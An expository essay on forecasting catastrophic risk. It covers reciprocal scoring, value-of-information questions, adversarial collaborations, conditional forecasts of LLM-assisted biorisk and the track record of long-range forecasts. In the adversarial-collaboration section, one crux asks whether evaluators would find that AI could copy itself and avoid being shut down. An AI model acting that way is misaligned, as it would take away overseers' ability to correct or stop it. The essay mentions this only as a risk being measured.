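### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks both the same question. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully should try to predict what that research would find, most obviously by researching the question themselves.

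However, forecasters can also agree without careful work. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that Anna always does the modelling, that the others know somebody will, and that everyone who does it reaches the same answer. Under these assumptions, only 500 million can win. The last assumption fits extinction forecasts poorly, since participants in the 2022 tournament still disagreed after months of work.

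In a more general model, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Each forecaster's research gives her an estimate that is right on average. She then reports a weighted average of her own belief and what she expects others to report. If she has no other information, she expects the others' estimates to centre on hers, so she reports her estimate honestly.

This result holds only if forecasters have no shared starting point. Suppose they have all read a report that estimates 100 million pandemic deaths, and one forecaster's own, equally reliable research points to 500 million. Her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects the others' research to average 300 million too, but they will combine it with the report's 100 million, so she expects their honest forecasts to average 200 million. If she cares only about the prize, her best forecast is therefore 200 million. If everyone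 cares only about the prize and keeps adjusting for the others' adjustments, they all end up saying 100 million and their research has no effect. If they all care equally about the prize and the truth, she says about 233 million. Well-known estimates of extinction risk could influence forecasters as the report does here.

### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people online to forecast ten outcomes less than four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win them by lottery, regardless of accuracy. They excluded people who rushed or failed basic checks, which left 1,284 participants. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the lottery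 group's errors, and lower numbers are better.

| Prize for | People | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 |

Paying people for matching the panel worked as well as paying them for matching the outcomes when judged by medians, but gave about two-thirds of the improvement when judged by means. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, the outcomes group did significantly better than the panel group (p = 0.03), though both again beat the lottery group. The outcomes and panel groups spent similar time on the task, with medians of 41 and 44 minutes respectively.

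This is good evidence that people will make an effort for a prize that doesn't depend on the outcome, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy and did not have to predict the participants' answers, so the experiment didn't test what happens when two groups try to predict each other.

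The second study did test this. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies. They had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. These assumptions avoid the problem that can make conditional markets misleading.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year. Later research supported their forecast that bans on large gatherings would have little effect, but it gave less support to stay-at-home orders. The teams' agreement is less impressive because they had a financial reason to agree and could draw on the same published models.

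The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be useful, but comparing the two teams would not have revealed the error.

### Can people win by guessing a shared mistake?

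Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks everyone else is too optimistic has a reason to give an overly optimistic forecast too. They reply that this stops being a good strategy if the others have strong records, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. That is reasonable for forecasts of next year's elections, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. An AI expert in the 2022 tournament who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and knew that superforecasters tended to give much lower figures, could have predicted their median well by answering about 0.38%.

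In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, although their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. A simple precaution is to ask forecasters for both their own belief and their prediction of the other team's median, and to publish both.

Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information freely. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping team membership secret or using more than two teams, to discourage people from colluding with a friend on the other team.

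In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the arguments better, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, that assumption makes people with low estimates look perceptive. If 70% of a group put the risk at 1%, 30% put it at 10%, and everyone expects the group's median to match their own answer, the 70% will predict the median exactly, whatever the true risk is. The worried participants did misjudge their colleagues' opinions, which counts slightly against their judgement but is not evidence that they misjudged the risk from AI.

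### Questions that would change minds sooner

Another approach is to look for a question that resolves soon and would change people's forecasts for 2100. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at p and the chance of some earlier event at q. She also says that her probability would become p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it didn't. To be consistent, these must average out to her present forecast:

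p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀

The question's value of information is how much she expects the answer to improve her forecast. One way to measure this uses the logarithmic score. An honest forecaster who says p expects a penalty of H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the expected improvement is:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Knowing for certain whether extinction would happen would remove the whole penalty, H(p). Dividing the VOI by H(p) therefore gives the question's value as a percentage of the maximum.

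The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. By the formula above, this question is worth about 5% of the maximum. Its value is low because the event, which would cut the forecast by three-quarters, will probably not happen.

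In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. Some events depended on earlier ones, so the result was a tree. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecasts of extinction.

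The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

| Question | Source | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills many people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
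| AI systems restrict many people's rights or assets, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning superhuman AI | Popular | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test | Popular | 0.27% |

Answers to the popular questions would barely reduce these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and even the best question would leave about 94% of it. That question won't resolve until 2050 unless the disaster happens first. There were few forecasters, they were mostly sceptical, and they had to answer quickly. They valued questions about actual harm most, while the experts, who were more worried, also valued questions about whether AI shares human goals. A monitoring programme that used only one group's questions could therefore fail to collect the evidence that would persuade the other.

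### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and sceptical forecasters was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people on each side. The worried participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to the institute's summary, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

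At the start, the median probability given for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had received more attention since the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

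The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from the two camps only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

One reason good cruxes are hard to find is mathematical. Each person's possible future forecasts must average out to their present one. If both sides give an event the same chance of happening, and the worried side would stay higher whatever the answer, the expected gap between them afterwards is the same as the gap now. A question can be expected to close the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how it will resolve. The institute found that expectations about events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement,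 and that the sides differed much more about later decades. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The result also depends on whether one measures the gap between forecasts in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose a worried forecaster would move from 20% to 28% if the METR test found dangerous abilities, and to 12% if it didn't. A sceptic would move from 0.1% to 0.55% or 0.05%. If the test found dangerous abilities, the gap would widen from about 20 percentage points to 27, but the worried forecast would fall from 200 times the sceptical one to 51 times. If it didn't, the gap would narrow to 12 points, but the ratio would rise to 240.

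Both sides also thought that knowing whether people like them would change their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. The institute thinks this is mostly because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust would suggest important new evidence. But if each person is waiting for the others to change their minds, they still need evidence from another source.

### A condition that came true early

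A conditional forecast is useful only if forecasters would actually hold the stated belief once the condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, allows a partial check because an AI model met one of its conditions years before most participants expected. The study reports the experts' median estimates of the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

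| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from getting around an AI model's restrictions and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected the two together to remove about 90% of the added risk, so they thought governments and companies could still greatly reduce the risk even if AI became dangerous.

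The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world where half of non-experts can make a live virus seems more dangerous than one where AI does well on a test about laboratory problems, yet its median forecast is slightly lower. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that 1.5% is only a rough figure.

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk had risen fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Anyone who gave both figures must have thought the condition had at most a 20% chance of being met, because a higher chance would have put their overall estimate above 0.3%.

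A later survey casts doubt on the fivefold increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, after o3 had met the condition. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the broader new definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys used different panels, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the first panel may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would also have many other abilities, which an AI that passes five years early may lack. A conditional forecast depends on what else people assume would be true if the condition were met, and those assumptions may be wrong.

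Respondents to the same survey predicted the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit group that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (five people) and 5.2% (four people). Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

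The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* combines results from several tasks and estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested were also weaker than those of 2026.

After Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the results, their median forecast for a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They also said that their median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. Repeating the trial would show whether they revise their forecasts as they said they would. Counting epidemics would take far too long. By the formula for sample size, distinguishing a probability of 0.3% a year from 1.5%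 would require more than 300 years of outcomes if 0.3% is right and about 1,600 if 1.5% is.

### Prizes that reward the wrong forecast

Badly designed prizes can encourage dishonest forecasts even on questions that resolve on time. Suppose 100 people compete for a single prize by forecasting ten independent disasters, and all believe that each disaster has a 1% chance. If 99 of them say 1% for every disaster and one says 0%, the one who said 0% wins if no disaster happens, which has about a 90% chance. Once most people say 0%, forecasters can stand out by predicting a disaster that nobody else expects.

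Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured a similar effect in simulations. They entered a forecaster who knew the true probabilities in a five-question contest against 30 others. With honest answers, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random contestant. Distorting one answer raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting one answer was much smaller in contests with ten or more questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving people lottery tickets according to their scores, so that every improvement raises their chance of a prize. However, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that some methods of scoring people against each other keep them honest only if they think the others' forecasts contain no information about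 the outcome.

Good Judgment Open had a flaw that matters especially for disasters. It averaged a person's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. A forecast from the first few days could therefore make up the entire score if the event happened at once, but only a small part if it never did. If an event has a probability t of happening during an initial period, can't happen later, and that period is a fraction i of the question's full length, the best initial forecast under this rule is:

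x = t/(t + (1 − t)i)

Under this rule, the best answer is 74% for an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question, and 88% for an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for the second case, apparently because they entered 1% as 1.) They note that if the site had existed at the start of the Cuban missile crisis and had carried a question on nuclear war within two years, the rule could have badly inflated the forecasts when accurate ones were most valuable.

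The solution is to divide by the question's planned length instead of the time it was open. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its superforecasters' platform used a proper scoring rule. But the incentive can remain even under a correct rule if people care more about points they will receive soon. One highly ranked forecaster on another site admitted to this on a question about antitrust lawsuits. A "yes" could have earned him points quickly, while a "no" would probably have taken five years, by which time he didn't expect to care about his score.

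Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. On Metaculus, nine of the ten top-ranked forecasters commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one leading forecaster said he had commented less after realising that his comments helped his rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast. A biologist who knows that a virus is easy to make would then have a reason to tell the rest of the group.

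## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody has a track record of forecasting global catastrophes, because none has happened since people began putting probabilities on them. Researchers have instead scored forecasts of related things, such as AI test results, the price of hydrogen, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. The estimates of accident risk for reactors and the Space Shuttle are closer to the subject, but those accidents are far smaller than a global catastrophe and happen often enough to count.

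### The first results of the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had 172 questions by the institute's count, which apparently treats each deadline as a separate question, so more than three-quarters were still open. The resolved questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

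Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

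Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
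| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and here the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

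The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The near-tie between the two groups may therefore partly depend on how many questions of each kind resolved first.

The AI results favour the experts, but by how much is unclear. The experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But all four could have happened because language models improved faster than expected. In that case, together they provide little more evidence than one outcome would, or roughly 3 to 1. The results also test only forecasts of how fast AI improves, not of how dangerous it is.

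### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that kept following their trend.

A rule that always predicts no change can score best on a short test even if it is a bad guide to risk. Suppose 20 unrelated disasters each have a 5% chance of happening. A well-informed forecaster says 5% each time and a complacent one says 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the complacent forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the well-informed one gets 0.0025. If one disaster happens, the well-informed forecaster does only slightly better, scoring 0.0475 against 0.05.

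Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It beat a forecast of no change, though the evidence for this was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat extrapolating the past trend. For a quantity with a long history, forecasters should therefore start from the trend and depart from it only with good reason. A catastrophe that has never happened has no trend to extrapolate, and assuming no change would put its probability at zero.

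### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored much older forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

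Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear programmes and border disputes because these develop slowly and leave clues that forecasters can use, whereas nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years in advance. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules. The base-rate rule gives every case a probability equal to the proportion of cases in which a change occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

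| | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Base rate, known in hindsight | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Over five years, neither group beat the rule of always predicting no change on nuclear weapons, much as in the 2022 tournament. Over 25 years, both groups beat it because more had changed by then. The tournament's results may therefore have been disappointing partly because the institute compared the forecasts with the rule so soon.

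Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than non-specialists at telling which countries would declare and test nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but had strong reasons not to, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about.

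Specialists in border disputes, by contrast, scored about the same as everyone else. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Knowing a subject well evidently helps only if the knowledge bears on what happens next, which is hard to tell in advance.

The evidence for the nuclear specialists' skill is also weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, Pakistan in response to India, so those two successes were hardly independent. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and deadline as separate cases, which overstates the strength of the result. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that participants spent roughly a minute on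 each country and that the organisers were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Averaging forecasts helped most when they looked 25 years ahead. There, a simple average was slightly more accurate than a more elaborate method designed to combine separate pieces of evidence, although the elaborate method was more accurate at five and ten years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that special knowledge is useful for the first decade, after which forecasters disagree mostly because of random error.

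### A forecast of nuclear war that came due

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Among scored long-range forecasts, this is about the closest to a forecast of global catastrophe, though the use of a single small weapon would have counted.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
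| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

In 1997, the specialists' average forecast gave an 89% chance of 25 years without nuclear use, and the other forecasters' gave 82%. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but this is very weak evidence about who was right. The outcome favours the specialists' forecast by a factor of only 1.09, so someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible in 1997 should now prefer the specialists' by 52% to 48%.

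Tetlock and colleagues calculate that one nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 on these questions and the others 0.73. The specialists' better scores over the first 25 years are also little help in forecasting the rest of the century, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years.

### What older technology forecasts can show

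People have published long-range forecasts of technology for decades, but Luke Muehlhauser found little usable record of their accuracy when he searched for one in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains that forecasters rarely gave probabilities and that many of their predictions were too vague to judge. One prediction from 1964, for example, was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, and it is unclear whether the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 counts.

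Even when forecasts are precise, we can't tell whether their success reflects skill or easy questions without comparing them with a simple rule. In 1980 someone predicted that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was only about 3% too high. But population changes slowly, and extending the trend might have done as well.

Muehlhauser found several systematic reviews of past forecasts, including one by Fye and colleagues from 2013 and one by Kott and Perconti from 2018. He concluded that they all shared many of these weaknesses. Fye and colleagues did compare forecasts with random guesses, but he did not find their model of guessing convincing.

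Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up to the 2013 review from the same researchers, covering more than 400 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. The accuracy rate for old technology forecasts can therefore depend as much on how they are marked as on the forecasters. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

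### Does accuracy fall with distance?

The evidence that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead is less clear than one might expect. Tetlock found that political experts' accuracy declined towards chance over five years, but the decline was small, mainly because they were not far above chance to begin with. According to figures Open Philanthropy quotes, the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. For people forecasting outside their own field, the figures were about 14% and 13%.

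In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters were clearly better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods.

Two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, have data on somewhat longer periods. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, analysed more than 40,000 forecasts from each site, made between a day and ten years before the answer was known. Across all questions, the time between forecast and answer had almost no correlation with error (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook).

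Within a single question, later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones. Across questions, though, long-range forecasts can score better. On PredictionBook, forecasts more than five years ahead had an average Brier score of 0.140, against 0.162 for those under a year (lower is better). Such averages mostly reflect differences between the questions, because people ask different questions about the distant future. For example, it is much easier to forecast whether a small country will leave the United Nations within eight years than whether the left will win a close election next month, because the answer to the first is almost certainly no.

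Data from PredictionBook and Metaculus can't show how far ahead people can forecast. niplav fitted curves to estimate the time horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. For individual forecasts on PredictionBook, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. On Metaculus, the same two types gave 3.6 years and one day. These estimates depend too much on the choice of curve to support any claim about forecasts for 2100.

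### AI forecasts that were too early, then too late

Predictions of human-level AI have a longer history than most forecasts, and for decades the results were mostly disappointing. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined the 95 dated predictions mentioned earlier. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

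The cluster around 20 years may be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has about a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will put the median date 20 years away. If a year passes without AI and the person learns nothing else, the median will still be 20 years away, so a date that keeps moving later is not in itself evidence of an error.

If forecasters had kept giving a median of 20 years until human-level AI from 1950 onwards, their forecasts would have implied only about a 12% chance of reaching 2012 without it. The long wait is therefore some evidence, though not overwhelming, that such forecasts were too optimistic. It can't show whether a particular expert who gave a date such as 2040 was wrong.

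Reputation was a poor guide to who would be right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases in detail. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, would have seemed the most reliable source at the time, but their predictions were wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised AI researchers with his attacks, foresaw many of the difficulties. Volunteers who checked Ray Kurzweil's predictions from the 1990s found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which is a reason to have someone other than the forecaster assess predictions.

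Forecasters had typically overestimated AI progress, but by 2022 they were typically underestimating it, as the tournament's forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad show. Most experts in the institute's biosecurity study also predicted that AI would match top virologists years later than it did. Peter McCluskey says many superforecasters had learned from the earlier record to discount excitement about AI. A forecaster who did so would have been less accurate than one who ignored that record.

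Expectations about AI spending may also have contributed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's spending forecasts with an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in about 13 months at 91% a year but takes more than six and a half years at 11%. Forecasters who expected slower growth in spending had good reason to expect slower progress on the benchmarks too.

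The benchmarks in the tournament measure performance on tests with clear answers, which is easier to improve than the ability to run a company or a laboratory. The results therefore don't mean that forecasters should predict earlier dates for every AI milestone.

### Small probabilities on platforms and markets

Forecasting sites and exchanges often check their calibration by grouping forecasts by probability and counting how many events in each group happened. On PredictionBook, for example, when users with fewer than five forecasts gave events an 80% to 90% chance, only 50% to 60% of them happened. More experienced users were much less overconfident. Events also happened less often than users expected, especially over longer periods, perhaps because people find it hard to give a plausible story about the future a low probability.

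The checks are much less informative for probabilities well below 5%, where most forecasts of catastrophe fall. If a market prices 100 unrelated events at 2% each and is perfectly calibrated, two should happen on average. But there is a 13% chance that none will, and about a 5% chance that five or more will. An observed rate anywhere from 0% to 4% is therefore unremarkable, and a hundred contracts are too few to tell whether events priced at 2% happen 1% or 3% of the time.

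Grouping forecasts into wide bands can hide even larger errors. Suppose a site has 1,000 forecasts between 0% and 10%, half at 1% and half at 8%. If all are correct, the expected number of events is 45. If the true chance for the 1% group is 0.1%, a tenfold error, the expected number falls only to about 40. Luck alone could easily move the total by 13 in either direction, so the chart would look fine in both cases. The evidence on cheap Polymarket contracts has the same limitation.

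The 25-year forecasts can't show how accurately people estimate very small probabilities. Participants had to choose from a scale with steps of ten percentage points and round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero, which could mean 4% or one in a million. Tetlock and colleagues say they should have used a continuous scale.

### Weak skill or too small a test?

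In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. This may be because skill at short-run questions has little to do with judging distant catastrophes, or because 38 questions are too few to show who has that skill.

Several findings fit the idea that forecasting skill carries over only weakly to new subjects. Superforecasters did no better than experts when the questions moved from world affairs to AI and energy. Specialists in border disputes could not forecast borders better than other people. Tetlock and colleagues admit in their reply to Taleb that neither they nor their critics know how rare events have to be before their methods stop helping. But the superforecasters and experts in the tournament both easily beat the public, so at least some of their ability, or their willingness to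 work at a question, carried over to unfamiliar subjects.

The small size of the test explains the lack of a correlation just as well. With 169 participants, luck alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores would also make a real correlation look smaller. If nine-tenths of the differences in scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.45 between skill and views on risk would appear as only about 0.14. Nobody knows how large a part luck played, but it could be large, because the test had only 38 questions on a few related subjects, and many were about unlikely events that did not happen.

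The second explanation seems safer for now, because the test could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. But it does not support the claim that good short-run forecasters can be trusted about extinction. Even if there is a correlation, it would only show that accurate forecasters lean towards one side, and they could still share a mistake about events unlike any they have been scored on.

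More data may not settle the argument over long-range forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues point out that doubters can dismiss every success as luck or an easy question, while believers can blame every failure on poor training or a badly designed study. They want both sides to state in advance how much each possible result would change their minds, and to keep a public record of whether they follow through.

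The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. The 25 years without nuclear war favoured the proliferation specialists by the same margin.
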